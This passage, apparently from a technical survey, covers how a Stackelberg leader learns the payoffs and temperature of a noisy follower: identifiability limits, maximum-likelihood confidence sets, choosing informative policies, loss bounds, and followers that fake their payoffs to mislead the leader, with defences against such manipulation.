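The leader can learn $x/\tau$ and $y/\tau$ but not $x$, $y$ and $\tau$ separately, because doubling all three doesn't change the follower's behaviour. Many estimation methods therefore take the temperature as given. For example, *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of $1/\tau$ between 4 and 16 from experiments with people, for payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1.

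A leader that keeps facing the same follower over the same payoffs needs only the ratios of payoff differences to temperature, since these determine the follower's response to every policy. It needs the separate values if the stakes rise or the follower has to hurry. The leader can estimate them by offering a known payment, provided that the follower values money in proportion to its amount. For example, if paying the follower 0.25 each time it chooses R raises the log odds of R from 1 to 1.5, then $0.25/\tau = 0.5$ and the temperature is 0.5.

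The follower's actions also don't reveal any bonus that depends only on the leader's action. With $m$ leader actions and $n$ follower actions, this leaves $m(n-1)$ payoff differences to learn, and Wu and colleagues show that these are enough to find the leader's best commitment. Such a bonus does affect the follower's choice if the leader can make its action depend on the follower's. Suppose the leader commits to T after L and to B after R, and both L and R earn the follower 1, so it mixes evenly. A bonus of 10 whenever the leader plays T would raise the value of L to 11, and the follower would favour L. For this kind of leader, Chen and colleagues find that the actions leave only one thing unknown, a constant added to the payoff of every pair of actions in a state.

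For a follower that plans ahead, the hidden changes include the one described earlier, which adds $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ to each reward, with $\phi$ equal to zero once the game ends. The soft Bellman equations show why. If the soft value of each next state falls by $\phi(s')$, the new action value is

$$Q(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] - \phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] = Q(s,b) - \phi(s).$$

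Every action in $s$ loses the same amount, so the policy stays the same and the soft value of $s$ falls by $\phi(s)$, as assumed.

This ambiguity is harmless only if the leader assigns the change to the right event. The false belief in the earlier gate example comes from treating a payment of 0.3 on reaching G as a fixed payment of 0.15 for venturing. The two are equal on average at $\theta = 0.5$, but the belief is wrong at every other $\theta$.

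### Why one policy is not enough

At $p = 0.25$, the leader can infer from log odds of 1 only that $0.75\,y - 0.25\,x = \tau$. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do $x = 0$ and $y = 1.33\tau$, which describe a follower that is indifferent between its actions when the leader plays T. A leader that believed these values would commit to $p = 1$ and expect a payoff of 3. If the true temperature were 0.5, it would get 2.24, whereas the best commitment would yield 2.77. The leader could never discover the mistake by collecting more data at $p = 0.25$.

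A second policy does. If the log odds are $+1$ at $p = 0.25$ and $-1$ at $p = 0.75$, then

$$0.75\,\frac{y}{\tau} - 0.25\,\frac{x}{\tau} = 1, \qquad 0.25\,\frac{y}{\tau} - 0.75\,\frac{x}{\tau} = -1,$$

and both ratios equal 2.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that, at any fixed temperature, there is a game in which observing the follower's actions under a single leader policy is not enough, whichever policy the leader chooses. In that game, no method can guarantee the leader a loss below a certain positive amount with probability greater than 1/2, however many actions the leader observes.

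Each leader policy gives $n-1$ independent log odds, so $m$ linearly independent policies are enough to recover the $m(n-1)$ unknown differences, however many actions the follower has. Wu and colleagues prove that this works in any finite game if the leader can observe the follower's exact probabilities.

Security games need even fewer policies. Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, in *Three Strategies to Success*, assume that the attacker's payoff from each target is linear in the probability of a guard there. With $n$ targets, this leaves $2n-1$ unknowns, because each target has two coefficients and the attacker's actions don't reveal a constant added to every payoff. Two policies give $2n-2$ equations, one too few, and three are enough if they differ sufficiently at every target and avoid certain coincidences. This is useful for wildlife protection, where rangers often have years of records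 from a handful of patrol schedules. The schedules needn't have been effective, because the recovered payoffs can be used to predict the attacker's response to any schedule.

### Maximum likelihood and its confidence set

The leader sees only a sample of the follower's actions, never their exact probabilities. Suppose the follower's payoff is $r(a,b) = \phi(a,b)^\top\omega$, where $\phi$ now stands for a list of known features and $\omega$ for $d$ unknown weights. Under the leader's policy $\mu_k$, action $b$ has average features $\psi_k(b) = \sum_a\mu_k(a)\,\phi(a,b)$. The procedure has three steps.

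1. Record each commitment $\mu_k$ and the follower's action $b_k$.
2. Choose $\omega$ to maximise the log-likelihood
$$\mathcal{L}(\omega) = \sum_k\Big[\frac{\psi_k(b_k)^\top\omega}{\tau} - \log\sum_b\exp\big(\psi_k(b)^\top\omega/\tau\big)\Big].$$
3. Keep as plausible every $\omega$ whose log-likelihood is within $\beta$ of the maximum.

The log-likelihood is concave, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at an inferior local maximum. At an unconstrained optimum, the average features of the observed actions equal the averages predicted by the fitted model.

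The curvature of $\mathcal{L}$ determines how precise the estimate is. Each observation adds its Fisher information to this curvature, which is the covariance matrix of $\psi_k(b)$ divided by $\tau^2$, with $b$ drawn from the follower's response. Chen and colleagues prove that with $\beta$ of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors, the confidence set contains the true weights with high probability. The squared error, measured using the average covariance over $T$ observations, is then of order $d/T$.

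Measuring the error this way gives little or no weight to errors that the follower's choices can't reveal. An error that raises the estimated payoffs of all the follower's actions equally has no variance across them and doesn't affect the predicted response. An error that concerns only actions the follower rarely takes also has little variance, but it can hurt the leader later if the leader adopts a new policy that makes those actions attractive.

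In the running game, take $x$ and $y$ as the weights. The covariance is

$$\nu(L)\,\nu(R)\begin{pmatrix} p^2 & -p(1-p)\\ -p(1-p) & (1-p)^2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero for every $p$. At $p = 0.25$ the data can't distinguish $(x, y)$ from $(x+3t,\, y+t)$ for any $t$. Suppose the follower plays R in 73 of 100 rounds. With $\beta = 1.92$, the usual 95% threshold for one unknown, the leader can conclude that the log odds lie between 0.57 and 1.45. The confidence set is therefore an infinite strip in the plane of possible $x$ and $y$. Data from a second policy make it finite.

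### How noise helps

A perfectly rational follower shows only which action it likes best. By trying many values of $p$, the leader could find the point where the follower switches from R to L and learn that $x = y$, but in larger games that search can take very many queries. Wu and colleagues cite earlier methods for rational followers that may need exponentially many in the worst case. A noisy follower also plays its inferior actions, and how often it plays them shows how much worse they are.

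They give an example where this matters. The follower has two actions, an inferior one that pays it 0.9 and another that pays it 1, whatever the leader does. The leader's first choice earns it 100 if the follower takes the inferior action and 0.9 otherwise. Its second choice earns it −99 if the follower takes the inferior action and 1.1 otherwise. A leader that ignored the inferior action would make the second choice. But with $1/\tau = 7.6$, a value Wu and colleagues take from experiments, the follower takes the inferior action 32% of the time, so the second choice would average about −31, compared with 32 for the first.

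Too much noise is also a problem, because a follower that plays almost at random reveals little with each action. The table shows roughly how many observations the leader needs at each of two policies to estimate $y/\tau$ with a standard error of 10%.

| The two values of $p$ | $\tau = 5$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 10,100 | 240 | 22,000 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 25,100 | 320 | 380 |
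| 0.4 and 0.6 | 130,000 | 1,350 | 120 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 505,000 | 5,100 | 260 |

Pure policies work best at the two higher temperatures. At $\tau = 0.1$ the follower almost never picks the worse action against a pure policy, so the leader gets better estimates from policies closer to the tie, where both actions appear. Moving too close makes the two equations nearly identical, which magnifies errors in the log odds when the leader solves for $y$.

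Wu and colleagues' algorithm makes the same adjustment. It starts with the leader's $m$ pure policies, and if the follower's answers to one of them concentrate on a single action, it replaces that policy with an even mixture of itself and a random one. For payoffs accurate to within about $\varepsilon\tau$ on average, the basic version needs on the order of

$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}$$

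observations, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $\rho$ is the smallest probability of any follower action under the policies used. Since $\rho$ can fall exponentially in $1/\tau$, low temperatures remain difficult. In their simulations the adjustment helped with fairly rational followers, but it also became less effective as the followers approached perfect rationality.

### From estimation error to the leader's loss

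The leader needs a good commitment more than it needs accurate payoffs. For a game of $H$ steps with leader rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues bound the amount by which the leader overestimates a policy's value by the sum of two terms:

$$\text{the leader's own Bellman error} \;+\; H\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_b\big|\hat\nu_h(b \mid s_h) - \nu_h(b \mid s_h)\big|\Big].$$

The Bellman error measures how far the leader's value estimates are from its true reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It would exist even if the leader could predict the follower perfectly. The second term comes from misjudging the follower's response $\nu$ as $\hat\nu$. In the running game, the leader that expected 3 from $p = 1$ and got 2.24 knew its own payoffs, so its whole error came from misjudging the follower's response.

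For a myopic follower, the response error is at most of order $1/\tau$ times the typical payoff error, plus a smaller squared term. The payoff error is measured after subtracting its average across the follower's actions. By the likelihood guarantee, the main part of the response error therefore shrinks like $\sqrt{d/T}$, multiplied by a factor that is large if the past policies provide little information about the policy the leader is considering.

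How the leader should handle the remaining uncertainty depends on whether it can still experiment. If it can, Chen and colleagues use optimism, which means choosing the policy that would be best under the most favourable payoffs in the confidence set. After 100 rounds at $p = 0.25$, the strip still allows for a follower that prefers R even after T, so $p = 1$ might earn 4. The optimistic leader tries $p = 1$, sees mostly L and rules out such a follower.

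A leader with only old data should be pessimistic and judge each policy by its worst plausible result. If the payoffs could be any size, the leader would stay at $p = 0.25$, where the worst case is 2.53. At any other $p$, the strip allows a follower that always plays L, which would leave the leader with at most 2. Chen and colleagues prove that both approaches also work for followers that plan ahead, although the leader must then estimate the transitions too.

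### Choosing policies that teach the leader most

An optimistic leader seeks high payoffs and learns about the follower as a by-product. Bergerault and colleagues study a repeated one-shot game in which the leader instead chooses policies in order to learn. After a warm-up, their algorithm commits in each round to the policy that gives the most Fisher information in the directions where the estimate is still uncertain, then updates the maximum-likelihood estimate. At the end, it computes the best commitment for the estimated payoffs.

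They show that an estimation error lowers the leader's payoff only to the extent that it changes the predicted response at two policies, the truly optimal one and the one the leader chooses.

No method can learn very fast. With $d$ unknown weights and $K$ observations, they construct a game in which every method has an expected loss of at least

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

for some possible follower, where $R_{\max}$ is the leader's largest payoff in absolute value. The result requires $d \ge 32$ and $K \ge 4d$. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as much data. Their own algorithm has a loss of order $d/\sqrt{K}$ with high probability, ignoring logarithms and a factor that grows as the temperature falls.

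This matches the lower bound's dependence on $K$. Bergerault and colleagues also state an expected loss of order $\sqrt{d/K}$, which would match its dependence on $d$. That second match is less certain, because converting the high-probability bound into a bound on the expected loss would normally keep the extra $\sqrt{d}$.

The warm-up is the most demanding part of the guarantee because its length contains the factor $e^{2S/\tau}$, where $S$ bounds the size of the weights. If the leader treats all four follower payoffs in the running game as unknown, $S$ must be at least $\sqrt{2}$, which makes the factor about 290 at $\tau = 0.5$ and $2\times10^{12}$ at $\tau = 0.1$. In practice the algorithm can run with a short warm-up or none, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

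Bergerault and colleagues tested this method on a simulated anti-poaching game, in which rangers choose patrols and use where poachers go to learn what they want. Over 50 runs, it roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including committing to random policies and three methods that learned from samples of an equilibrium a real leader would already have to know. The payoffs it learned from 1,600 poacher actions also helped the rangers plan for new objectives. The simulated poachers followed the Gibbs model exactly, so the test compares ways to gather data but doesn't show whether the model fits real poachers.

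In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) study games with continuous actions in which the follower sees the leader's action. The leader picks the action that gives the most Fisher information, measured by the trace, determinant or smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values and become approximately normally distributed. If choosing actions in order to learn raises the leader's cost, the leader minimises its expected cost minus a bonus for information, which it gradually reduces to zero. With quadratic costs, the leader's action then converges to the optimal commitment.

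These results assume that a single leader action can identify all the unknowns. This holds in the earlier quadratic example when the temperature is known. The follower's variance gives $k+c$, the sum of its weights on distance and effort, and its mean action then gives $k$, unless the leader's push exactly cancels the starting distance. The assumption fails in the running game, where the determinant and the smallest eigenvalue are zero for every $p$. The leader therefore can't use either to choose a policy, and if it uses the trace, it could keep choosing the same uninformative one. Measuring the information accumulated over all rounds, as Bergerault and colleagues do, avoids this.

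Experiments also depend on the follower knowing each new policy. If it infers the policy from past play, as in the model of Karabag and colleagues, a leader that alternates between $p = 0.25$ and $p = 0.75$ will appear to play $p = 0.5$. The follower then plays R half the time under both policies, and the leader wrongly concludes that the follower has no preferences. Keeping each policy for many rounds reduces the problem. Pure policies are the easiest to recognise, and Karabag and colleagues show that a leader that always plays the same action loses nothing to such inference after one round.

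### Followers that teach the leader something false

All these methods assume that the follower's actions reflect its true payoffs and temperature. A follower that knows the leader is learning may accept worse payoffs now to get a better commitment from the leader later.

Suppose the follower in the running game has a true temperature of 0.1. The leader knows the follower's payoffs, estimates its temperature and commits to the optimal $p$ for that estimate. The follower can act as if its temperature were higher while the leader is estimating it, and then either return to its true temperature or keep imitating the higher one. The payoffs below exclude the entropy reward.

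| Temperature it imitates | Leader's $p$ | Follower and leader if it drops the act | Follower and leader if it keeps it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (honest) | 0.318 | 0.67, 3.27 | 0.67, 3.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.94, 3.06 | 0.81, 2.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00, 2.00 | 0.73, 2.54 |

By imitating a temperature of 1, the follower persuades the leader that the leader's policy hardly affects it, so the leader plays T all the time. The follower then plays L and gets almost its highest possible payoff. Pretending loses the follower 0.19 a round while the leader is experimenting at $p = 0.25$ and $p = 0.75$, but the follower gains 0.33 a round once the leader has committed. It therefore recovers the loss from 100 rounds of pretence within 57 rounds of the leader's commitment. Even a follower that never stops pretending ends up better off than an honest one, and the leader cannot tell it from a follower that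 really is that noisy.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analyses a perfectly rational attacker that fakes its payoffs. One guard protects two targets, worth 3 and 1 to the attacker, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. A defender that knows these values guards the first target three-quarters of the time, which gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender −0.25. If the attacker behaves as though both targets were worth 1, the defender guards them equally, and an attack on the first gives the attacker 1.5 and the defender −0.5.

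They prove that in security games, it is always optimal for the attacker to make the defender play its maximin policy, which maximises the defender's worst-case payoff. The defender could have computed that policy without any data, so it gains nothing from learning. They ignore the payoff the attacker gives up during the learning phase and assume that it continues the deception afterwards. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the follower can also compute optimal or near-optimal fake payoffs in more general games. *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022) studies attackers that spread the deception over many steps.

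### Defending against deception

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader facing a follower of unknown type can gain by learning, on average over types, even if nothing limits the follower's strategic behaviour, including deception. The leader has to plan for the follower's incentives from the start, and the paper computes the optimal plan with a mixed-integer linear program.

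Gan and colleagues have the defender commit in advance to a rule for using what it learns. In their example, the defender could guard the second target one percentage point less than would be optimal for the payoffs it learned. An attacker pretending to value both targets equally must then attack the second one to keep up the pretence, which earns it only about 0.5, less than it would get by being honest. For a finite list of possible attacker types, they give an efficient algorithm for finding the rule with the highest worst-case ratio of the defender's payoff to what it would get if the attacker were honest.

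They also propose a simpler rule for unknown types. If the reported payoffs leave the attacker indifferent between several targets, the defender randomises over which attack to induce, with softmax probabilities based on its own payoffs. This doesn't hurt an honest attacker, which is equally well off with any of those targets, but a lying attacker can't count on getting the outcome it wanted. In simulated games, deception reduced the defender's payoff very little unless the attacker could pretend that its interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. When it could, both rules generally helped, and the optimal rule sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss.

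In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, Butler, Nguyen and Sinha study how an attacker can distort the temperature estimate. In their model, many attackers share the same known payoffs and an unknown temperature, and one perfectly rational attacker adds misleading attacks to the data. The maximum-likelihood temperature makes the predicted average payoff equal the observed average, so the rational attacker can raise the estimate by attacking low-payoff targets and lower it by attacking high-payoff ones.

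Suppose honest followers in the running game have $\tau = 0.5$ and the leader observes them at $p = 0.25$. If the deceiver adds one action for every four honest ones, it can move the estimate to any value between 0.39 and 1.46. If the estimate is 1.46, the leader commits to $p = 1$ and gets 2.24 from the honest followers instead of 2.77.

A leader that knows how much of its data could be false can work out which true temperatures could have produced its estimate. An estimate of 1.46 is consistent with any true temperature of 0.5 or more. The policy with the best worst case over that range is $p = 1/2$, which earns 2.5 from honest followers at every temperature. Butler and colleagues also consider which lie the deceiver would find most profitable. They prove that the true values consistent with a given estimate form an interval, find its ends by binary search, and plan for the worst case within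 it. In their simulations, this significantly raised the defender's payoff and reduced the deceiver's gain. But they assume that the deceiver expects a naive defender, and a deceiver that anticipated the correction might choose a different lie.

The damage also depends on how much deception the follower can afford. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a repeated game with quadratic costs, in which the leader sees the follower's actions with some noise. The follower isn't a Gibbs player. It plays its best response plus a deliberate deviation, and the expected sum of squared deviations over $T$ rounds can't exceed a budget proportional to $C_T$. In the worst case over follower types, the leader's total shortfall, relative to knowing the follower's type, grows as

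$$\max\{\log T,\; \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

With a small budget, the shortfall grows only logarithmically, as it would with an honest follower. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the shortfall, however much data the leader collects. No learning rule can avoid this as long as the leader keeps the same form of incentive, because a leader that distinguishes two similar types accurately gives one of them a reason to imitate the other. The leader can achieve the best possible growth rate without knowing the budget by using a simple rule, which corrects the follower's past actions for the effect of the leader's own estimates and then averages them.

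Güçlü and colleagues also found a case where the follower's deception helped the leader. The leader's biased learning rule estimated the follower's type at 46% of its true value on average, while the follower wanted the leader to believe it was 300%. A small amount of manipulation raised the estimate to 48% and reduced the leader's shortfall by about 0.3%. With a larger budget, manipulation hurt the leader again.
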